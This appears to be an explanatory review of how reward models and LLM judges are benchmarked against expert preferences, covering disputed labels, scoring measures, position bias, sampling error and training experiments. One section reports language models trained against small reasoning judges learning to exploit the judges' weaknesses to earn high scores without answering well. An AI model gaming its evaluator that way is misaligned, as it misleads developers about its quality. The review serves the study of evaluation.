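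The reward models' scores mostly did not reflect disagreement among people. If they had, the two answers in a disputed pair would have received closer scores than the two answers in an agreed pair. The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen disputed pair had a smaller score gap than a randomly chosen agreed pair, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. On MultiPref, the rate was 49% for Skywork and 40% for Nemotron, two leading reward models of 2024, so Nemotron's gap was more often larger on the disputed pair.

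An LLM judge did little better. In MultiPref, it named a winner on 73.8% of the pairs on which annotators disagreed and 73.1% of those on which they agreed. In HelpSteer2, it named a winner less often on disputed pairs, as it should, but the difference was small (57.3% compared with 64.6%). These models also date from 2024 or earlier.

Training on every annotator's label, instead of the majority's, made the model less confident about all pairs but no better at recognising the disputed ones. The researchers had more success with a model that predicts a mean and a variance for each answer's score, which lets it represent an answer that some people love and others hate. This model was as accurate as the standard ones at predicting which answer annotators preferred. It ranked the disputed pair correctly 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, which is better than chance but too unreliable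 to replace asking several people.

### How a forced choice can favour the wrong judge

Some disagreements arise because the rating form allows only one answer. An economist who considers two answers reasonable still has to pick one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares this format, called forced choice, with response sets, in which raters mark every option they consider reasonable.

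They separate three sources of variation in human ratings: real differences in how people interpret the task, lapses of attention, and the habits that people fall back on when they have to choose one of several reasonable options. If nobody makes mistakes, the share of experts who choose A is

$$\theta_A + f\,\theta_{AB}$$

where θ_A is the share who consider only A reasonable, θ_AB is the share who would accept either, and f is the chance that someone who would accept either picks A. Suppose 40% of economists accept only A, 20% accept only B and 40% accept either. If those who accept either usually pick the shorter answer, and B is shorter, f might be 25% and the vote would be tied. If they usually pick the longer one, f might be 75% and A would win with 70%. The vote changes by 20 points, although nobody's view of what is reasonable has changed.

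This can also rank the worse judge higher. In an invented set of 100 pairs, for example, experts see a clear winner on 50. They would accept either answer on the other 50, but they usually pick the more cautious one.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the clear winner (50 pairs) | 48 | 35 |
| Matches the experts' forced choice on the rest (50 pairs) | 10 | 45 |
| Score with forced choices | 58% | 80% |
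| Score with response sets | 98% | 85% |

Judge 2 scores higher than Judge 1 under forced choice because it favors cautious answers, as the experts do, even though it chooses wrongly on 15 of the 50 pairs with a clear winner. With response sets, either choice counts as correct on the other 50 pairs, and Judge 1 scores higher.

The published version of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Judges selected by their agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. The tasks included rating whether comments are toxic, a label with vague boundaries, so results could differ for expert preferences between long answers. But the same problem can affect any benchmark that makes experts choose between two defensible answers, including a test of reward models.

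### Unstated criteria and changes of mind

If experts could state exactly how they judge, a benchmark builder could record those criteria and work out which disagreements are real. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tested how far stated criteria explain experts' scores. Nine experts, three language technology researchers and six people from the IT industry, scored business proposals on six qualities, such as technical validity and innovativeness. Each then filled in a questionnaire about their background, their criteria and their reasoning on some examples.

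The researchers edited a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to imitate each expert's scores. They first gave it a few scored examples and the expert's background, then added the expert's stated criteria. Adding the criteria made exact matches less frequent for seven of the nine experts and more frequent for only one. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 31.7% to 18.3%. Adding the experts' reasoning on examples also lowered accuracy for seven of the nine, compared with background alone.

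Lin and colleagues suggest that expert judgement is partly tacit, meaning it depends on experience and trade-offs that people can't fully put into words. This is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The experts filled in the questionnaire after scoring the proposals, so the researchers acknowledge that some of the criteria may be later rationalisations. The model may also have been too weak to apply the criteria. Its average accuracy on innovativeness was 4.1%, less than guessing would achieve even on a ten-point scale, which suggests it consistently scored too high or too low.

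The paper's explanation of which qualities are hard to predict is also uncertain. According to the paper, models match experts more easily on qualities they can judge from the proposal itself. Technical validity, at 36.4%, fits this explanation. But market size came second, at 34.5%, and the paper lists it elsewhere among qualities that often require outside knowledge.

The experts scored some proposals again about three months later. Of these scores, 37.5% stayed the same, 25% fell by one point and 37.5% rose by one. These percentages would fit a sample of as few as eight scores, so the true rate of change could be quite different. A one-point change also doesn't necessarily reverse a preference between two proposals.

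A split vote can reflect different views among experts or inconsistent choices by experts who agree. If every pair splits 83 to 17, five in six experts may hold one view and the rest another, or all of them may hold the same view and each choose against it one time in six. The votes would look the same either way, but a benchmark's builder could distinguish the two cases by showing some pairs to the same experts again a few months later. Experts who had voted with the minority would mostly repeat their choices if they held a different view, and mostly switch if they had slipped.

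### What to do with disputed pairs

When experts disagree on a pair of answers, a benchmark's builder can drop the pair, label it with the majority's choice, keep the full distribution of votes, or accept more than one choice as correct. Suppose 25 economists judge two pairs of answers to the carbon-price question. The first pair contrasts a good and a bad argument for a tax, and the economists prefer the good one by 22 to 3. The second contrasts a good argument for a tax with a good argument for tradable permits. The economists prefer the argument for the tax by 14 to 11, but most of them say either choice would be reasonable.

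| Method | Good vs bad argument for a tax | Good arguments for a tax and for permits |
|---|---|---|
| Drop disputed pairs | Good argument | Removed |
| Take the majority | Good argument | Tax |
| Keep the distribution | 88% for the good argument | 56% for the tax |
| Accept a set | Good argument only | Either |

Dropping disputed pairs gives clear labels and avoids penalising a model for a defensible policy. *Diverging Preferences* recommends this for general evaluations. The researchers used a reward model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark scored by an LLM judge, and read them. In 21, some models complied and others refused, and the judge always favoured compliance. In another six, one of the models asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and the judge preferred the other response in five. A model deliberately trained to ask for clarification would lose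 points on such prompts.

For contested questions, though, dropping disputed pairs removes much of what the benchmark is supposed to test. It would also remove pairs on which one expert noticed a subtle error that two others missed. Dropping disputed pairs also works poorly with small panels, because if experts overall split 60 to 40 on a pair, three chosen at random will still agree 28% of the time. Keeping only the unanimous pairs in the research-report data would leave about 3,270 of 5,651. If experts overall were evenly split on all the dropped pairs, they would also be evenly split on about a quarter of the pairs kept, where the panel agreed by chance.

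Using the majority vote as the label keeps every pair, needs few experts and gives a single label for calculating accuracy. More votes make the label more reliable, as they did for the attorneys who compared legal documents. But a 13–12 vote and a 25–0 vote produce the same label, so a reward model gets as much credit for guessing a near tie correctly as for recognising a bad argument. On questions with opposed camps, the label also depends on which camp has more members on the panel. The majority can also be wrong if only one member of the panel knows the subject well enough to spot a mistake.

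The distribution of votes preserves the difference between a near tie and a clear win. A builder can still calculate the majority from it, or check whether a reward model is less confident when experts are divided. Lin and colleagues favour modelling a range of expert views because experts may reasonably apply different standards.

A distribution is only useful if it is reasonably precise, and that takes many votes. With 25 experts, the standard error of an even split is 10 percentage points, so a 14–11 vote is consistent with an evenly divided field. At 25 experts per pair, the roughly 17,000 judgements in the research-report study would have covered only about 680 pairs. The panel may also not represent the field, and the percentages don't explain why the experts disagree. A 60% vote for A could reflect a difference in values, a difference in taste or an error in B that 40% of the experts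 missed.

If experts can accept more than one answer, a benchmark's builder can tell whether they are divided between two answers or find both acceptable. Forced choices can't distinguish these cases. When every expert accepts both answers, a reward model should score them about equally. When experts are divided, a single score for each answer will leave out something that matters to half of them.

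Recording every answer an expert finds acceptable also takes little extra work. After each choice, the expert says whether choosing the other answer would also have been reasonable. Busy or cautious experts may say yes too often. When an expert accepts both answers, either choice counts as correct, so a benchmark with many such pairs gives even a poor reward model a high score. Some experts are also stricter than others about what counts as reasonable. The builder can limit both problems by asking for a reason whenever an expert accepts both answers, and by reporting scores separately for pairs with one acceptable choice.

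A sensible compromise for a benchmark of contested questions is to show every pair to three experts, with the extra question, and a random sample of a few hundred pairs to about 25 experts. The sample would show how opinions are distributed and where the ceiling lies, and the larger set would cover more questions. The builder should also publish every expert's vote. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 originally came with only combined labels, and *Diverging Preferences* could study the disagreements because the datasets' creators shared the individual votes.

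## How agreement is scored and what the score predicts

Reward models are usually scored by pairwise accuracy, measured against the labels that the benchmark's builder has chosen for each pair, including the disputed ones. Other scores capture things that accuracy misses, such as how confident the model is. All of these scores cover only a fixed set of answers, so developers also need to know whether training with a higher-scoring reward model produces a better language model. Sometimes it does, but training can go badly wrong even with a reward model that scores well.

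### Four measures of agreement

| Measure | Question it answers | Result of guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | Does the model pick the answer that experts prefer? | 50% |
| Best-of-N accuracy | Does the model pick the best of N answers? | 25% for four answers |
| Rank correlation | Does the model put many answers or systems in the same order as people do? | 0 |
| Calibration | Does the model's confidence match how often it is right? | A Brier score of 0.25 if it always predicts 50% |

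**Pairwise accuracy** needs a rule for ties. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) excludes ties. Its benchmark, PPE, includes 16,038 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two unnamed models.

**Best-of-N accuracy** is harder to score well on. If a reward model ranked the good answer above any given bad one 80% of the time and its errors were independent, it would rank the good answer above all three bad ones only 51% of the time. The real figure is usually higher, because an answer that beats one bad answer will probably beat the others too.

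RewardBench 2 uses this measure for most of its items. Malik and colleagues tested LLM judges both by asking them to pick the best of the four answers and by asking them to rate each answer separately from 1 to 10. The judges often gave several answers the same rating, so a correct answer that tied with one other for first place earned half a point. The published score for each judge is the better of its two results, which gives LLM judges a slight advantage over scalar reward models.

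PPE extends the idea to 32 answers from one language model, some of them correct. Frick and colleagues tracked how often the reward model's top choice was correct as the number of answers grew from 1 to 32. This share keeps rising with a good reward model, but it can fall with others because a larger sample is more likely to include a wrong answer that the reward model overrates. The share fell for many reward models on a coding test.

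**Rank correlation** can compare rankings of answers, as Jiang and colleagues did with human ratings, or rankings of whole systems. PPE has each reward model rank 20 language models by how often it prefers their answers, then compares this ranking with the users' ranking.

A judge can be good at ranking language models but much less good at choosing between two answers, because each model appears in about 1,600 pairs and errors on individual pairs tend to average out in the ranking. Gemini 1.5 Pro, as a judge, agreed with users on only 65.7% of pairs, but its ranking of the 20 models had a correlation of 0.97 with theirs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a different prompt, had almost the same accuracy (65.3%) but a correlation of only 0.85.

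**Calibration** is how well the gap between two scores predicts how often experts prefer the higher-scored answer. By the Bradley-Terry formula, scores of 1.8 and 0.9 imply a 71% chance that an expert prefers the first answer, so if the scores are well calibrated, experts will prefer the higher-scored answer in about 71% of pairs with this gap. Doubling every score would leave accuracy unchanged but raise the implied chance to 86%, making a well-calibrated model overconfident.

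The Brier score measures both calibration and accuracy by averaging the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A prediction of 71% has a squared error of 0.08 if it is right and 0.50 if it is wrong. Frick and colleagues calculate the score for comparisons between systems, so their figures don't show whether a reward model is well calibrated on individual answers. Calibration on individual answers is more useful to know for contested questions, where experts may be evenly divided.

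### Showing each pair in both orders

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. It can only affect judges that read both answers together. A benchmark's builder can detect it by showing the judge every pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time.

If the judge sees each pair of answers in both orders, the builder can average its accuracy over the two, and guessing still scores 50%. A stricter rule gives credit for a pair only if the judge is right in both orders. Under that rule, a judge that guesses independently each time would score ½ × ½, or 25%, and one that always picks the first answer would score 0%. But a judge that consistently followed an irrelevant rule, such as picking the answer with more commas, would still score about 50%, so even a judge with no skill could get a strict score of 45%.

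Suppose a judge picks the better answer in both orders on 60 of 100 pairs and the worse answer in both orders on 10. On the other 30, its choice depends on the order. Its average accuracy is 75% and its strict accuracy is 60%. If it picks whichever answer comes first on 24 of those 30 pairs and whichever comes second on 6, moving an answer from second place to first raises its chance of winning by 18 percentage points. If the 30 pairs split 15 to 15, the judge is inconsistent but has no overall position bias.

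*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured position bias in four LLM judges. The judges compared the answers of 12 language models with those of GPT-4o-mini on 24 prompts, in both orders. On average, a model won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. This advantage varied between models, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25.

Always showing the tested model first can make comparisons between models unfair, because the advantage of coming first varies between models. Two equally good models with advantages of 1.3 and 15.9 points, one standard deviation below and above the average, would appear to be 7.3 points apart if both always came first. That is more than the median improvement of 7.0 points in 53 published comparisons that Anand collected. Some of the measured variation is probably due to chance, since the judges saw so few prompts,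 but the average bias alone is large enough to matter.

In Anand's audit of papers that compare systems using an LLM judge, only 15.9% reported controlling the order in which the judge saw the answers. That percentage is approximate because a language model did most of the coding for the audit, and the paper gives the sample as 227 papers in one place and 92 in another.

Judges still agree much more about which systems are better when they compare answers in pairs than when they rate each answer separately. When six current judges rated answers from 0 to 5, their disagreements about which systems were better produced 8 to 25% as much variance as real differences between the systems. When four judges compared answers in pairs, the figure was about 1%. The pairwise test was smaller and included some old, weak models that are easy to tell apart, but pairwise comparison kept its advantage when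 Anand removed those models.

### Scoring several good answers

In the Ties subset of RewardBench 2, every correct answer must outscore every wrong one, and the gap between the two groups must be wider than the spread among the correct answers. RewardBench 2 doesn't give the weight of each condition in the score. The example below uses invented scores from three reward models for answers to "Name a planet with rings."

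| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturn (correct) | 3.3 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Uranus (correct) | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Jupiter (correct) | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Mars (wrong) | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Venus (wrong) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Lowest correct score minus highest wrong score | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Highest correct score minus lowest correct score | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

Model 1 meets both conditions. Model 2 ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, but the gap between its scores for Saturn and Jupiter is twice the gap between its scores for Jupiter and Mars. Training with Model 2 would push a language model towards answering "Saturn" every time. Model 3 meets neither condition because it ranks Mars above Jupiter, even though it ranks the correct answer higher in five of the six pairs of correct and wrong answers.

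A benchmark of contested questions could use the same rule, but only where experts say several answers are equally good and the others are bad.

### Sampling error

A benchmark's questions are a sample of all the questions its builder could have asked, so a different sample would give a somewhat different score. If a reward model has accuracy p on n independent pairs, the 95% interval is approximately

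$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 65% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval is about ±4 percentage points with 500 pairs and ±2 points with 2,000. Halving the interval takes four times as many pairs.

Comparing two reward models on the same pairs is more precise than comparing their separate intervals, because only the pairs on which exactly one model is right affect the difference. Suppose one model scores 68% and another 65% on 500 pairs. Only the first model is right on 58 pairs, and only the second is right on 43. The difference is 3 points, with a 95% interval of about ±4, so the second model could well be better. With the same proportions on 2,000 pairs, the interval would be about ±2, and the difference would probably be real.

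The highest published score on a benchmark is often partly due to luck. If 20 models with a true accuracy of 65% were tested on 500 pairs, with independent errors, the highest score would average around 69%. Real models tend to fail on the same pairs, which makes the effect smaller.

In Malik and colleagues' published results for RewardBench 2, the top eight models scored between 75.3% and 77.2%. Treating every item as a right-or-wrong question gives the top score an interval of roughly ±2 points, so the order of those eight models means little. The six subsets have equal weight in the average, so one of the 160 items on following precise instructions counts about three times as much as one of the 495 items on staying on topic. As a result, most of the uncertainty comes from the three smallest subsets.

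The interval is wider still if several pairs share a question. Suppose 500 pairs come from 100 questions with five pairs each, and the correlation between a model's results on pairs from the same question is 0.2. The benchmark is then as precise as one with about 280 independent pairs, and the interval at 65% accuracy grows from ±4.2 to ±5.6 points.

More pairs can't remove every source of error, as Anand shows for benchmarks that use LLM judges to compare systems. The same algebra applies when experts label pairs to compare reward models. If each expert labels every pair, the error variance in a comparison has the form

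$$\frac{a}{n_{\text{pairs}}} + \frac{b}{n_{\text{experts}}} + \frac{c}{n_{\text{pairs}}\,n_{\text{experts}}}$$

Here b measures how much the comparison between reward models depends on which expert provides the labels. Having the same expert label more pairs does not reduce it. A carbon-pricing benchmark with 5,000 pairs labelled by one supporter of carbon taxes would measure precisely which reward model agrees more with that economist, but the result could change if another economist labelled the pairs.

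Anand estimated the smallest difference in win rate that a researcher could reliably detect using LLM judges. With one judge and 500 prompts, it was 10.1 points. Increasing the number of prompts to 805 reduced it only to 9.8, while adding a second judge at 500 prompts reduced it to 7.5.

### PPE: training nine language models

None of these scores directly measures whether a reward model is good for training. To test this, Frick and colleagues trained nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a different reward model. Most of the reward models had scored high on the original RewardBench.

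The original Llama model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each of the nine reward models ranked them. To make training pairs, the researchers took each reward model's top-scoring answer to a prompt as the preferred answer and a lower-ranked one as the rejected answer. They drew the rejected answer's rank at random and used the same rank for all nine reward models. They then trained a copy of the Llama model on each reward model's pairs using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model to make preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. The nine copies differed only in which reward model ranked the answers.

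Users of Chatbot Arena then compared answers from the nine copies and three unmodified Llama models without knowing which model wrote each answer. They cast 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024. Five copies scored above the original model, and four scored below it but within the margin of error. The best copy led the original by 38 points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 55% of comparisons. The copy trained with the largest reward model, which has 340 billion parameters, scored lowest of the nine.

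Pairwise accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes predicted these results best, and the paper reports a correlation of 0.77 for its evaluations overall. Measures of how well a reward model ranks the 20 systems had almost no predictive value. This makes sense because training requires the reward model to choose among answers that the same language model wrote to the same prompt. A reward model could rank systems well by recognising their styles, but that wouldn't help it choose among 16 answers from Llama.

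Accuracy on questions with verifiable answers also predicted the results, though less well. Giving more weight to the categories where a reward model was weakest raised the correlation to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a language model can exploit any area where its reward model is weak.

RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results. This suggests that by 2024 RewardBench could no longer identify which of the leading reward models was best for training. It doesn't mean that a low score is a good sign, since nearly all the models tested had high scores.

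A correlation of 0.77 across nine reward models has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. The true correlation is probably lower, because the researchers compared many combinations of measures and categories and reported the strongest. The two reward models that produced the best copies came from a team that included several of the paper's authors, although blind voting limits how much this could have affected the outcome.

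Both the accuracy scores and the final results were based on the judgments of Chatbot Arena users, so it is unsurprising that the scores predicted the results. In an equivalent test for an expert-labelled benchmark, experts would compare the trained language models. PPE gives some reason to expect a similar link, but economists' preferences may be harder for a reward model to learn than ordinary users' preferences.

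### RewardBench 2: selecting answers and training on them

Malik and colleagues tested two uses of reward models. One was best-of-N sampling, in which a small language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests, and each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest. Reward models with higher RewardBench 2 scores tended to select better answers (correlation 0.87).

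That is stronger evidence than PPE's nine models provide, but the two correlations aren't directly comparable. The 113 reward models ranged widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. The researchers also chose a fairly weak language model because stronger ones answered so many prompts correctly that the choice of reward model made less difference.

For the second test, they trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 of the reward models, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO has the language model write new answers throughout training and adjusts the model according to the scores those answers receive, unlike DPO as used for PPE. Before PPO training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine standard tests.

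| Reward model | Number tested | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on a Tulu model, with matching training prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but with poor benchmark scores | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Llama 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on a Tulu model, with different training prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

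RewardBench 2 identified bad reward models. Training with the worst one, which scored 6.1, made the language model much worse. But among the nine reward models in the first row, a higher score did not lead to a better result after PPO. The best result, 60.7, came from a reward model that scored 55.6, the second lowest of the nine.

The reward models built on Llama 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were best at selecting answers, yet training with them barely improved the language model. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 8B Instruct come from the same base model and differ only in their later training, so even closely related models can be a poor match. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the method behind a high-scoring reward model to their own language model, instead of using the reward model itself.

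One likely reason for the difference between the two tests is that PPO changes the language model, so the reward model has to score answers increasingly unlike those it was tested on. The size of the score gaps may matter too. Malik and colleagues cite earlier work which found that training also depends on how widely a reward model's scores vary among answers to the same prompt. A reward model that ranks every answer correctly but scores them almost equally gives the language model little to learn from.

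All but one of the standard tests in the best-of-N experiment mainly measure skills such as mathematics, coding and factual recall, so they provide little evidence about contested questions. *Open Rubric System* reports a more encouraging result for open-ended tasks, using an LLM judge that writes new criteria for each pair of answers. The judge outscored scalar reward models on RewardBench 2 and PPE, and using it in place of a scalar reward model also produced better language models. The judge's developers ran this test themselves. The judge also differed from the scalar model in much more than accuracy, so its higher scores may not have caused the improvement.

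### When good agreement fails in training

A higher benchmark score can also hide a serious weakness. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of judges built on small Qwen3 models, those that reason in writing before scoring an answer and those that score it immediately.

A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9 in place of human experts, and the researchers trained the smaller judges to reproduce its scores. They measured agreement on a fixed set of 738 examples, then used each judge to train small language models. gpt-oss-120b then scored the trained models' answers to 1,000 new prompts. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

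| Judge used for training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b on the fixed set | Trained models' final scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with criteria from gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, taught to reason from gpt-oss-120b's examples | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, taught to reason from gpt-oss-120b's examples | 89.3 | High |
| 4B, reasoning, without those examples | 85.1 | Low |
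| 8B, reasoning, without those examples | 86.0 | Low |

Agreement on the fixed set did not predict the final scores of the language models trained with each judge. The judge with the highest agreement, 89.7, led to low scores, while one with 85.9 led to high scores. Each of the six judges gave high marks to the models trained with it, so a developer who watched only those marks would have seen steady improvement in every case.

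Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from one of the highest-scoring models and found that it had learned to exploit weaknesses in the judges instead of answering well. The small reasoning judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, so they may have picked up its weaknesses. If so, an output that exploited a small judge would also exploit gpt-oss-120b.

The problem also appeared on an automated benchmark with a different judge. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 is the judge. This was higher than the scores of Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and GPT-4.1 itself (78.6%). On a second part, which uses hard prompts, the Llama model scored 86.2%, compared with 60.6% for GPT-4.1. All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer judges may resist these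 particular outputs, but a language model trained against a newer judge could find different weaknesses.

A fixed test covers only the kinds of answers its builder collected, but training can push a language model toward any kind of answer the judge scores highly. Suppose a judge greatly overrates a kind of answer that makes up 1 in 10,000 of a language model's outputs. A test of 4,000 answers, arranged in 2,000 pairs, has a 67% chance of containing none of this kind. A training run with eight answers to each of 117,000 prompts, as many as Liu and colleagues had, would produce about 94 of them even if the language model never changed. Because the judge rewards each one, they become more common as training continues.

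A benchmark's builder can look for such weaknesses by training a language model against each leading reward model and asking experts to compare its answers from before and after training. This would show whether the answers had improved, which a second LLM judge may fail to detect. The builder would have to repeat this for new reward models, since each may have different weaknesses.

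## How well reward models and LLM judges agree with experts

In two large tests on long answers labelled by qualified people, the best LLM judges match the label on 63 to 65% of pairs. Existing reward models often do worse, and on some expert judgements they do no better than guessing. Training on labels from the same kind of expert helps a lot. Most of these scores are for models from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

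### SciArena-Eval

Zhao and colleagues built SciArena-Eval, a benchmark for LLM judges, from researchers' votes on SciArena. The 102 researchers who cast the first votes had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers. In about a third of their questions, they asked the model to explain a concept. In a quarter they asked about the state of the art, and in 23% they asked about challenges and limitations, such as those in characterising large RNA molecules for use in medicine.

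The benchmark has 2,000 pairs of answers, 500 each from natural science, healthcare, engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. Zhao and colleagues left out ties and chose, in each field, 250 pairs where the vote went to the first answer and 250 where it went to the second, so a judge that always picks the same position scores 50%.

The 14 results cover LLM judges but no reward models. OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 65.1%, followed by o4-mini at 64.8% and GPT-5 at 63.2%. The median is 60.5%, and the lowest score is 57.5%, from Llama-4-Maverick. Each score has a 95% interval of about ±2 points, so all the judges beat guessing, but the order of the top three is uncertain. None of the judges is newer than GPT-5, released in 2025.

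Researchers agree with each other far more often than models agree with them. Zhao and colleagues had a second researcher with a similar background judge 400 pairs, and the two agreed on 82%, ranging from 78% in the humanities and social sciences to 87% in healthcare. Researchers who judged their own pairs again after at least two weeks made the same choice 94% of the time, so some of the disagreement between researchers probably reflects real differences of opinion.

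With 82% agreement, the best possible judge would match one researcher's vote on 82 to 90% of pairs, according to the formula for the agreement ceiling. So o3 achieved 38 to 47% of the possible improvement over guessing. This is a rough estimate because the formula assumes only two options, while researchers could also call a tie or mark both answers as bad.

### What sways the judges

One reason for the gap may be that the judges can't open the papers the answers cite. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) examined 12,249 SciArena pairs to find which features of an answer are associated with winning. They compared researchers' votes on these pairs with the choices of three general models (Llama, Gemma and Qwen) and Skywork-Critic-70B, a generative reward model. Their regression estimates each feature's effect while holding the others constant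 and controlling for which models wrote the answers.

Each effect below is for a one-standard-deviation difference between the two answers. Citing a wider range of sources raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points with the researchers and by 5.2 to 7.5 points with the models. More citations in total lowered it by 3.5 points with the researchers and by 12.8 points with Skywork-Critic. Gemma and Qwen strongly favoured longer answers, while length had no clear effect on the researchers or Skywork-Critic.

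The researchers could look up the cited papers, but the models had only the authors' names and years. A model can therefore count citations but cannot tell whether a paper supports the claim. Zhao and colleagues found that researchers favoured answers with supporting citations and marked down answers with irrelevant ones. Some of the judges' errors may therefore come from missing information rather than poor judgement. Showing the judges the retrieved passages that the answers drew on would test this.

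### LFQA-E

Fan and colleagues tested more kinds of evaluator, including reward models, on the 7,323 comparisons in LFQA-E. Their ten annotators, who had studied the relevant subjects, listed the key points in the reference answer, checked which of the two answers contained them, and chose the more complete answer or called a tie. Two annotators judged each comparison, and their agreement had a kappa of about 0.65.

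The accuracies below are averages of the English and Chinese scores:

- **Simple rules:** 47.7% for picking the longer answer, and about 53% for two measures of similarity to the reference.
- **Scalar reward models:** 52.2% and 54.0% for two Skywork models.
- **Generative reward models:** 58.4% and 59.5% for two models from the RM-R1 series.
- **Small models trained to evaluate text:** 55.1 to 59.4%.
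- **LLM judges:** 45.2 to 60.1% for five general models, 58.7% and 60.9% for the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini, and 62.5% for GPT-5.

Three more people, all with doctorates, scored in the 70s. GPT-5 is again the newest model with a published score.

Because ties are allowed, guessing among the three options would score about 33%, not 50%. The tie option lowers nearly every model's score, but it probably explains little of the difference between scalar reward models and LLM judges. Scalar reward models could predict a tie only if two scores matched to three decimal places, and LLM judges rarely predicted ties either. Among seven judges, GPT-4o was the best at recognising ties, and it found only 9.2% of those in English and 14.6% of those in Chinese.

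The ranking of the models also depends on the language. Auto-J, a small model trained to evaluate text, did best in English with 66.8% but scored only 51.9% in Chinese. English has five times as many comparisons, so Auto-J would rank much higher if scores were averaged over all comparisons instead of over the two languages.

Fan and colleagues also ran several judges on the older set that Xu and colleagues' experts labelled. Qwen2.5-32B, a 2024 model, scored 74.2%, GPT-4o 70.0% and GPT-5 68.9%. In the original study, always picking the longer answer scored 68%. The set has only 260 judgements, so each score has an interval of about ±6 points, and there is no good evidence that GPT-5 did better than that rule.

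### Training on scientists' ratings

General-purpose reward models may do poorly because they weren't trained on expert preferences. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) tests this with scientists' ratings of novelty, feasibility and probability. The researchers built each preference pair from one scientist's ratings and used the pairs to train Qwen3-14B as a scalar reward model. Training required a larger gap between the model's scores when the scientist's ratings were further apart.

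On pairs held back from training, the biology model agreed with the scientists on 69% of pairs for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. The social science model scored 64%, 62% and 67%. Three leading models from RewardBench scored close to chance on the same task, and the best of them, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scored between 49 and 55%. An LLM judge using o4-mini scored between 41 and 55%.

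Two scientists agreed with each other only 61% of the time, less often than the trained models agreed with scientists. At that level of agreement between scientists, a model could agree with them at most about 73% of the time. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* therefore gives good evidence that expert preferences follow patterns that a reward model can learn, even where existing reward models have not learned them. It is less certain whether the trained models would also agree with experts on a different task.

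Judges can also give scores close to the experts' without ranking the options as the experts do. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), a human panel and several AI judges assessed research proposals for 20 research questions. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, gave scores nearly as close to the panel's average as an individual reviewer's, but its rankings agreed less with the panel's than individual reviewers' rankings did. This comparison may overstate the reviewers' agreement with the panel, because the panel's average may have included each reviewer's own ranking.

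### Judges agree with each other more than with people

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that experts would pick the same answer as several LLM judges that agree with each other. The paper tests three current LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and two "decision models" (Jev and Perplexity's Decider), which are classifiers that return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation.

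The LLM judges scored texts against rubrics on nine samples from public datasets with human labels. On all seven samples that mostly use ordered levels, such as 1 to 5, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. This was also true when the judges reasoned for longer and when Rao and Callison-Burch used more expensive models.

One of the seven samples contains long answers to questions from the "Explain Like I'm Five" forum. Jev and the three LLM judges agreed more with each other than with the labels, averaging 0.70 and 0.46 respectively on a form of kappa for ordered levels. The Decider matched the exact level most often, at 71.7%. An individual human rater matched the rounded average of the other raters 55.4% of the time.

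A rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the answer scores 68.1%, and no judge's accuracy differed significantly from that. A model could match most of the labels by recognising ChatGPT's style, so these results don't show that the models judge the answers better than people do.

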